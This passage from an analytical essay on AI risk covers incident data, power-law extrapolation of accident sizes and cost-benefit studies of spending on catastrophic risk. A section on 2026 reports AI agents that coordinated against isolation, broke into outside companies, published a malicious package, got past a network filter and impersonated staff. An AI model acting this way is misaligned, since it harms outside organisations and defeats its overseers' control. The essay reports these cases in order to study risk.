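| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

Harmful chatbot conversations rose by about two thirds, but the share of conversations that were harmful fell by almost half, so whether chatbots became more dangerous depends on whether one measures total harm or harm per use. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's. Mengesha and colleagues' model gives only a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 32% probability that the data are inconclusive.

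Self-driving cars are one of the few cases with good data, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared this official record with 75 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database had no incidents for 57% of the months, and reports arrived 170 days late on average. The researchers concluded that press reports and statistical models are not enough to establish how risk is changing without experts who know the technology to interpret them.

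Because incidents are under-reported, small harms must be more common than the records show. Under-reporting also makes claims about trends, and about how much more common small harms are than large ones, less reliable. New laws won't fill the gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's and New York's reporting rules cover only a handful of developers and don't require public disclosure.

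### AI agents on real systems in 2026

The AI Incident Database (2026) noted "a pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents among its new entries for February to April 2026. Its roundup for the following three months has a category for agents that act on other people's accounts, infrastructure or money, including during tests.

The best-known case happened in July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack in its August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently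 to find out how the test was scored. The attack ended on July 13. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest break-in was in April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, one model also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

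The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied similar behaviour in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment and succeeded in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

| Case | Harm done | Failure of control |
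|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Break-in at one company | Isolated agents coordinated, and OpenAI took a week to identify them |
| Anthropic's models | Break-ins at three organisations, malicious package on 15 systems | Models reached real networks from tests meant to be contained |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | None | A model exceeded its assignment in about three runs out of ten |

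The harm done in these cases puts them near the bottom of every severity scale. Nobody is known to have died, and nothing suggests losses near $1.4 billion, the threshold for what Stix and colleagues call "bounded" loss of control. California's rule on reporting a loss of control would not have covered the real break-ins, because it applies only when someone is killed or injured.

But a low toll doesn't show that people had the systems under control. The damage an uncontrolled system does also depends on its goal and what it can reach. Agents whose goal is to find out how a test is scored have no reason to shut down a hospital. If the same isolation had failed around agents with a more destructive goal, the result could have been far worse.

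These cases were not small takeovers either, because OpenAI had told its agents to hack and human mistakes had connected Anthropic's tests to real networks. The break-ins count as loss of control under the EU's Code of Practice, since the companies could not reliably direct their systems. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control more narrowly, as cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so its definition excludes them.

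The British tests have an advantage over the other two cases because the institute counted its runs and could compare two models' rates under similar conditions. Nobody knows how many test runs at OpenAI and Anthropic ended without a break-in. But the institute's figures cover only completed attacks, so Astra's higher rate could mean that it was more inclined to exceed its assignment, or only that it was better at hacking.

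### Extending the curve to larger disasters

Incident records would be much more useful if they could show how often to expect disasters larger than any on record. Seismologists do something similar when they estimate how often large earthquakes occur from the frequency of small ones. Many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which frequency falls by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in size.

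Suppose that AI accidents with at least 10 deaths happen once a year. This is probably too high for the years so far, since the databases contain few single accidents that deadly. A power law would then give

accidents per year with at least x deaths = (x / 10)^(−α)

The exponent α determines how fast the frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. If α is 1, accidents with at least 100 deaths are a tenth as frequent as those with at least 10. If α is 0.5, they are about a third as frequent. The table gives the chance of at least one such accident in a century.

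| Deaths | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| At least 1 million | 0.1% | 27% |
| At least 800 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1.1% |

Both columns start from the same record of one accident a year, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 9,000 at 800 million deaths, the threshold for a catastrophe in the 2022 forecasting tournament. An exponent of 1 would make catastrophic accidents negligible next to everyday ones, while an exponent of 0.5 would make them about as likely as many of the risks that governments already plan for.

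The tournament's forecasts would require even lower exponents. α would have to be about 0.45 to match the superforecasters' 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and about 0.35 to match the experts' 12%. This large gap in percentages corresponds to a difference of only 0.1 in the exponent, which no existing data could detect.

A standard estimate of α has a margin of error of roughly α/√n, where n is the number of accidents above the starting threshold. With ten accidents and an estimate of 0.7, the margin is 0.22, so α could easily be between 0.48 and 0.92. The chance of a catastrophe in a century would range from 1.6% to 1 in 190,000. Even 200 accidents, each with at least 10 deaths, would leave a range from about 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 8,500.

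The existing records have problems besides small numbers. A rating of "severe" doesn't give the number of deaths, so nobody can fit a curve to the ratings alone. Under-reporting also changes the slope. If 100 accidents kill at least 10 people each, and one of them kills more than 1,000, the true exponent is 1. If the databases miss 90 of the smaller accidents, only ten remain, including the one above 1,000 deaths, and the exponent appears to be 0.5. Press bias alone could produce the whole difference between the table's two columns.

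The curve may also change shape. Many kinds of accident have a maximum size. A blackout can't spread beyond the connected grid, and a faulty medical device can harm only the people who use it. Such limits would make very large disasters rarer than a power law implies. But AI systems are becoming more capable and companies are connecting them to more of the economy, so a single failure in 2035 could do more harm than records from 2018 or even 2025 suggest. More use also means more accidents, but the number of accidents matters less than the exponent. If accidents became ten times as common, the chance of a catastrophe at an exponent of 1 would still be only 1 in 80,000.

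Takeover might be a separate mechanism that this curve does not describe, as some researchers argue. If so, its probability must be added to the curve's estimate. With an exponent of 1 and a separate 1% chance of a takeover that kills at least 800 million people, the total chance of a catastrophe that large is about 1%. Almost all of that risk comes from a process that does not appear in the accident statistics, and even a century of perfect records on car crashes and chatbot errors would not reveal it.

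None of this is evidence that the separate mechanism exists. A sceptic can reasonably ask why AI should be an exception when so many other hazards follow a regular pattern. The agent incidents are more relevant to that question than the accident statistics because they show how systems behave when they exceed their instructions, but they cannot be used to estimate the probability that such behaviour would end in takeover.

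### Accidents as warnings

Smaller accidents might also make larger ones less likely, as Carlsmith assumed when he expected people to respond to early failures.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative credits incident reporting with major safety improvements in aviation, health care and nuclear power, and according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database was explicitly modeled on aviation. But aviation has professional accident investigators, mandatory reports and good data on flights, and AI has almost none of these. Even in aviation, an accident does not always lead to action in time. After the first 737 MAX crash, the aircraft kept flying, and regulators around the world grounded it only after the second, less than five months later.

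AI companies responded to the agent incidents of 2026 faster than a pessimist might have expected, given how little harm the agents had done. No one had died, but companies in a fierce race still gave up time and probably revenue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company halted external hacking tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

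Incidents continued after OpenAI strengthened its controls. On September 20, while the company was training a model, an agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI, which had by then begun to release GPT-6 Astra, responded with another, broader pause. In late October, agents under test by a different company, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI and impersonated staff. Epoch had neither approved the attempt to exploit its website nor been notified of it. Three months after the Hugging Face attack, some testers were evidently still letting agents reach outsiders who had not agreed to take part.

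Governments have taken fewer binding measures. Six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on September 29 that commits them to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary.

It is too early to tell whether these responses reduced the risk of a much larger disaster. A company that tightens a network filter may prevent the next break-in without changing whatever led the agents to attempt it. Recorded incidents would fall, but a more capable system might still find another way out. A system that hid its aims might give no warning. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens, so any lessons must come from disasters that people survive.

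An accident can raise a forecaster's estimate of takeover risk even if it prompts changes that reduce the risk. She might put the chance of takeover at 2%, then raise it to 4% after a break-in shows her that isolation fails more easily than she thought. If companies then improve their security enough to remove a quarter of the risk, her estimate falls to 3%. That is lower than it would be without the improvements, but still higher than it was before the accident.

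## Cost-benefit studies and the choice of priorities

A government that had settled on a probability for AI takeover would still have to decide how to divide its spending between preventing takeover and protecting against blackouts, pandemics and asteroids. That choice depends on how it weighs harms of different sizes and how much its spending can reduce each risk.

### Expected deaths at the tournament's medians

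In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median forecasts for 2100 were a 3% chance of extinction and a 12% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Subtracting gives a 9% chance of a catastrophe that humanity survives. This figure is only an illustration, since the difference between two medians may not be anyone's forecast. The table applies the experts' and superforecasters' figures to a world of 8.2 billion people.

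| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths from extinction | 246 million | 31 million |
| Chance of a catastrophe with survivors | 9% | 1.75% |
| Expected deaths from such catastrophes at the minimum toll | 74 million | 14 million |
| Average toll at which the two are equal | 33% of humanity | 22% of humanity |

By the experts' figures, survivable AI catastrophes would account for more expected deaths than extinction if they killed over a third of humanity on average. An average that high is possible. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would starve 5.5 billion people on average, or two thirds of humanity. If survivable AI catastrophes were typically that deadly, they would account for about 495 million expected deaths, twice as many as extinction.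 If they typically killed one person in eight, extinction would account for more than twice as many expected deaths as they would. The tournament had no question about how many people a typical catastrophe would kill.

Small accidents account for far fewer expected deaths than extinction. An accident that killed 1,000 people would have to happen 246,000 times, or about nine times a day until 2100, to match the expected deaths from a 3% chance of extinction. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, it would still have to happen more than once a day. Someone who expects ten such accidents by 2100 would have to put the chance of extinction below about 1 in 800,000 to rank the accidents higher.

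Capping the harm changes this. If every disaster that kills more than a million people counts as a million deaths, extinction contributes only 30,000 expected deaths to the total, and 30 accidents would match it. Survivable catastrophes would count three times as much as extinction because they are three times as likely. Saeri and colleagues ranked risks by average severity on a scale with a similar cap.

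### What future generations add

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. Thorstad explains in *High Risk, Low Reward* that survivors of the first war could, and probably would, rebuild civilisation. The step from peace to the first war adds 99 times as many deaths as the step from the first war to the second, but Parfit thought the second step was a much greater loss because it would also end everything humanity might do later.

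Bostrom quantified this argument in 2013. If the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

The effect of future people on the ranking depends on how much weight they get. The next table uses the experts' medians and assumes that people alive today will live another 40 years on average, that generations of the same size would follow them indefinitely, and that the population soon recovers from any catastrophe short of extinction.

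| How later years count | Loss from extinction, compared with present lives only | Average toll at which survivable catastrophes match extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Only present people count | 1 | 33% |
| Discounted at 7% a year | 1.07 | 36% |
| Discounted at 3% a year | 1.4 | 48% |
| Discounted at 1% a year | 3 | None is high enough |
| Not discounted, for a million years | 25,000 | None is high enough |

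Shulman and Thornley say that American regulators must use discount rates of 3% and 7%. At those rates, later generations make little difference to the result of a cost-benefit study. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that such rates suit projects lasting decades and lead people to neglect human survival over thousands of years, and its main calculation uses a rate of zero.

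Extinction can come first without being given an enormous weight, though. With the experts' medians, it comes first if it is counted as three times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. With the superforecasters' medians, the factor has to be 4.6. If survivors took centuries to recover, survivable catastrophes would also reduce the number of future lives, and both factors would have to be higher.

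### Thorstad's objection

The last row of the table assumes that humanity would survive for a million years if it avoided this one disaster. Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* argues that people who believe existential risk is high can't justify that assumption, because later disasters would probably end humanity anyway.

In the simplest version, every century of human life has the same value and the same extinction risk, r. If humanity gets through the current century, it can expect 1/r centuries of value, including this one. Reducing the current century's risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 0.01/r centuries of value.

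| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Value of removing one percentage point now |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | Half a century |
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 6% of a century |
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 centuries |

Someone who accepts Ord's total of one in six and expects the same risk in every later century should value the reduction about an eighth as much as someone who puts the risk at 2%. The value becomes enormous only if the danger is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Anyone who gives AI safety overwhelming priority for the sake of the distant future therefore needs to argue both that AI is dangerous and that later centuries will be much safer.

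*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) identifies three errors that inflate estimates of the benefits of reducing existential risk. Some authors treat a cut in the total risk over all future time as if one generation could make it. They also ignore the other risks that would remain, and they assume that the future population will be close to the largest the world could support. To reduce the risk over humanity's whole future by even Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point, people would have to keep every later century safe too.

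*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that the long-run risk might be much lower than he assumes. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity will last 1,000 years on average, and if it is 0.01%, 10,000 years. Someone who finds both equally credible should expect 5,500 years, much longer than the pessimistic 1,000. The reply also argues that it would be overconfident to rule out survival for a billion years.

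Thorstad's argument makes astronomical benefits much harder to defend, but it leaves the 8.2 billion people alive today in the calculation.

### Counting only people alive today

Shulman and Thornley think governments should base their policy on the interests of people alive today. They reject the argument from future generations as a guide for democracies because it could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would never accept. They use ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

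In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that these measures would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans alive today.

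With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine 1,000 worlds that fit the current evidence and consider whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. This is a plausible guess, but it covers all the measures together. About 94% of the itemised cost is for pandemics, and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. To be worth $10 billion on the same conservative assumptions, the AI measures would have to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000.

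They also include Ord's 10% for AI in a 17% total risk of catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, although Ord's figure also covers takeovers that people survive. If half of those takeovers killed far fewer people, the total would be about 12.5%. This would hardly affect their conclusion, which requires only that the measures reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points.

### How much to spend on AI risk

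In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) considers only AI. He notes that Americans gave up about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in response to Covid-19, which killed around 0.3% of people. He reasons that if AI is at least that dangerous, a comparable effort could be worthwhile.

His basic formula is

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption. With cautious values for the other two, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

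Jones's full model gives higher figures. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

| Assumptions | Best spending per year, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
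| Future people count too, tripling the value at stake | 29.5% |
| Risk of 0.1% | Nothing |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

His model gives very different results depending on which of the tournament's two groups supplies the risk estimate. Spread evenly over the decades to 2100, the experts' 3% comes to about 0.4% a decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.05%. With Jones's other main values, spending is justified only if the risk is above about 0.24% a decade, so the experts' estimate justifies spending about 6% of GDP a year and the superforecasters' justifies no spending.

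That zero comes from the model's assumption that spending the first 0.1% of a year's GDP removes less than a thousandth of the removable risk. If some safety measures are much more effective, they would be worth paying for even at the superforecasters' estimate.

The model also leaves out disasters that humanity survives. Adding survivable catastrophes at the minimum death toll would raise expected deaths by 30% using the experts' median estimates and by almost half using the superforecasters'.

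Both studies recommend more government spending, but in very different amounts. Shulman and Thornley's AI measures cost at most $1 billion a year, while Jones's 1% of American GDP is about $280 billion. Shulman and Thornley added up the costs of measures they could name, whereas Jones assumed that more money would keep buying more safety at a given rate, without saying what the money would pay for. He told Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

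### Tractability and neglectedness

A large risk isn't always the best place to spend the next dollar, because the benefit also depends on tractability and neglectedness. Tractability is how much of a problem extra effort can remove. Neglectedness is how little effort others already make, which matters because they tend to take the easiest opportunities first.

Suppose a power company can halve the chance of an otherwise certain blackout that would kill 1,000 people, saving 500 lives in expectation. If the extinction risk is 3%, as the experts estimate, a research programme would save as many by reducing that risk by one part in 492,000. A small reduction in extinction risk could therefore be worth more than a large reduction in blackout risk. But engineers can test whether they have made the grid safer, while nobody can measure such a tiny change in the chance of extinction or be sure that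 the programme didn't increase it.

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* cites a review of decades of studies in which measures against ordinary disasters typically returned about $4 for each dollar spent. No such body of studies exists for measures to prevent AI takeover.

Spending on the different dangers has little to do with expected deaths. NASA spent about $325 million on its DART mission, which changed the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022. Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-million risk from asteroids and comets this century implies only 8,200 expected deaths from extinction. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years to deal with pandemics and other biological threats. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* puts spending on catastrophic AI risks in 2020 at about $50 million, and Shulman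 and Thornley mention $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation.

DART alone cost about $40,000 for each expected death from an asteroid. The AI figure is 20 cents for each expected death using the experts' median estimate, or $1.60 using the superforecasters'. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because asteroid defence also protects cities from much smaller objects, which hit far more often. The AI figure is also six years old, and a current one would be hard to calculate because AI companies have commercial reasons to make their products reliable and controllable, and some of that work also reduces the risk of takeover.

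Saeri and colleagues mention ISO 31000, an international risk management standard that advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. This is a reasonable start, but it would direct money to a danger even if nobody knew how to reduce it. In their own results, experts gave dangerous capabilities a higher chance of catastrophe than competition between developers, but thought practical measures would lower each chance by about 9.5 percentage points. A government that wanted the largest reduction would have no reason to favour one over the other, unless one was cheaper to address.

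### The reliability objection

All these calculations need a probability of AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use the existing estimates. They consider three ways to justify a probability.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past event is similar enough. Another is to work from a reliable theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids by estimating the frequency of large impacts from many small ones and calculating their effects, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The remaining method is the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesswork presented as a number.

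A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of very small risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet showing that the first was better would take around 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

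They also argue on political grounds that when a government restricts people's freedom, it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess about extinction isn't one. They worry most about expensive or coercive policies, such as stopping AI development or restricting the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

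The usual reply is that people who ignore the probabilities still implicitly assume a value for them. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, a government that rejects a $10 billion AI safety programme acts as if the programme would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by less than about 1 in 65,000. Officials may never have thought about that figure, but their decision makes sense only if the true reduction is smaller or they have better uses for the money.

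One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asks how they can be confident in their claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asks why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not have to be helpful if it is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in a note that puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. That seems right for a ban on open models, which would impose a definite loss on many people for an uncertain benefit. The argument is much less persuasive against research grants, which restrict nobody and would be worth the money even if the usual estimates of the risk were far too high.

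In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests asking experts for three percentages that add up to 100%: how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, how strong the evidence against it is, and how much remains unknown. An expert who puts the probability at 25% might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, with nothing unknown, or that it is 0.1% for and 0.3% against, with 99.6% unknown. Expected loss is the same in both cases, but in the second there is much more reason to pay for research before committing to anything irreversible.

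The difference between ignorance and confidence that no catastrophe will happen matters when governments combine expert opinions. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. Their combined confidence is 32% if the rest of their answers is ignorance, but it can be as low as 3% if the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn's method doesn't determine how much to spend, and he accepts that people are just as likely to guess three numbers badly as one. But he points out that admitting how little anyone knows could support stronger action, because it leaves a catastrophe highly plausible.

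### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Attention is limited too. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply, argues that the bigger the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious discussion.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether discussing existential risk from AI makes people care less about its present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who saw news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society, or its benefits. Participants worried much more about immediate harms, such as bias, than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried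 about immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Gilardi says the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, that worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. It is weaker evidence about institutions, which have limited staff and time. A regulator with 20 staff can't assign all of them to both dangers at once, and a legislature may have time to pass only one AI bill a year. An experiment in which people read headlines also can't show the effects of years of news coverage.

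Extinction warnings may still be a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern about AI rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. They suggest people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. A campaigner who worries mainly about takeover might therefore do better to talk about present harms, if the policies people then support also reduce takeover risk.

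### Measures that reduce both risks

Some policies could reduce the risk of both a takeover and smaller disasters. Shulman and Thornley recommend research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, and on understanding how they work internally. Both kinds of research could prevent a deadly malfunction in a power grid as well as a takeover. Isolating AI agents better during tests would stop small break-ins and make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape.

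Pandemic defences show how strong the case for such measures can be. Shulman and Thornley write that Covid-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, so reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Their pandemic measures cost less than that, so the measures would be worthwhile even if extinction were impossible. The calculation is also based on a kind of disaster that has happened.

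Past disasters can't yet justify AI safety spending in this way, because no AI accident on record has done damage on that scale. A $10 billion programme whose only benefit was to prevent a trillion-dollar AI disaster would have to reduce the chance of one by a percentage point to break even. Carlsmith's 2021 estimates put that chance at 13.5% by 2070, so the programme would have to remove about a thirteenth of it. That is possible, but much harder than achieving the reduction of 1 in 65,000 that would justify the programme if it prevented global catastrophes.

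Other measures help with one risk and may worsen another. An AI system that runs a grid with fewer mistakes than human operators would prevent deadly blackouts, but it could also leave the power company dependent on it. Slowing AI development might reduce the risk of takeover, but people could miss out on cures for diseases, as Shulman and Thornley acknowledge.

The choice of weights matters most for refuges. Suppose a hidden shelter could keep 5,000 people alive through a disaster that killed everyone else. At a 3% chance of such a disaster, it would save 150 expected lives, which at $10 million each would justify spending $1.5 billion. A government that counted only present lives could probably save more people by making hospitals and power stations safer. But if the 5,000 could rebuild civilisation, the shelter would also allow all the generations that followed them to exist. Shulman and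 Thornley therefore treat refuges separately, and argue that governments should fund them to the extent that voters are willing to pay for the sake of people not yet born.
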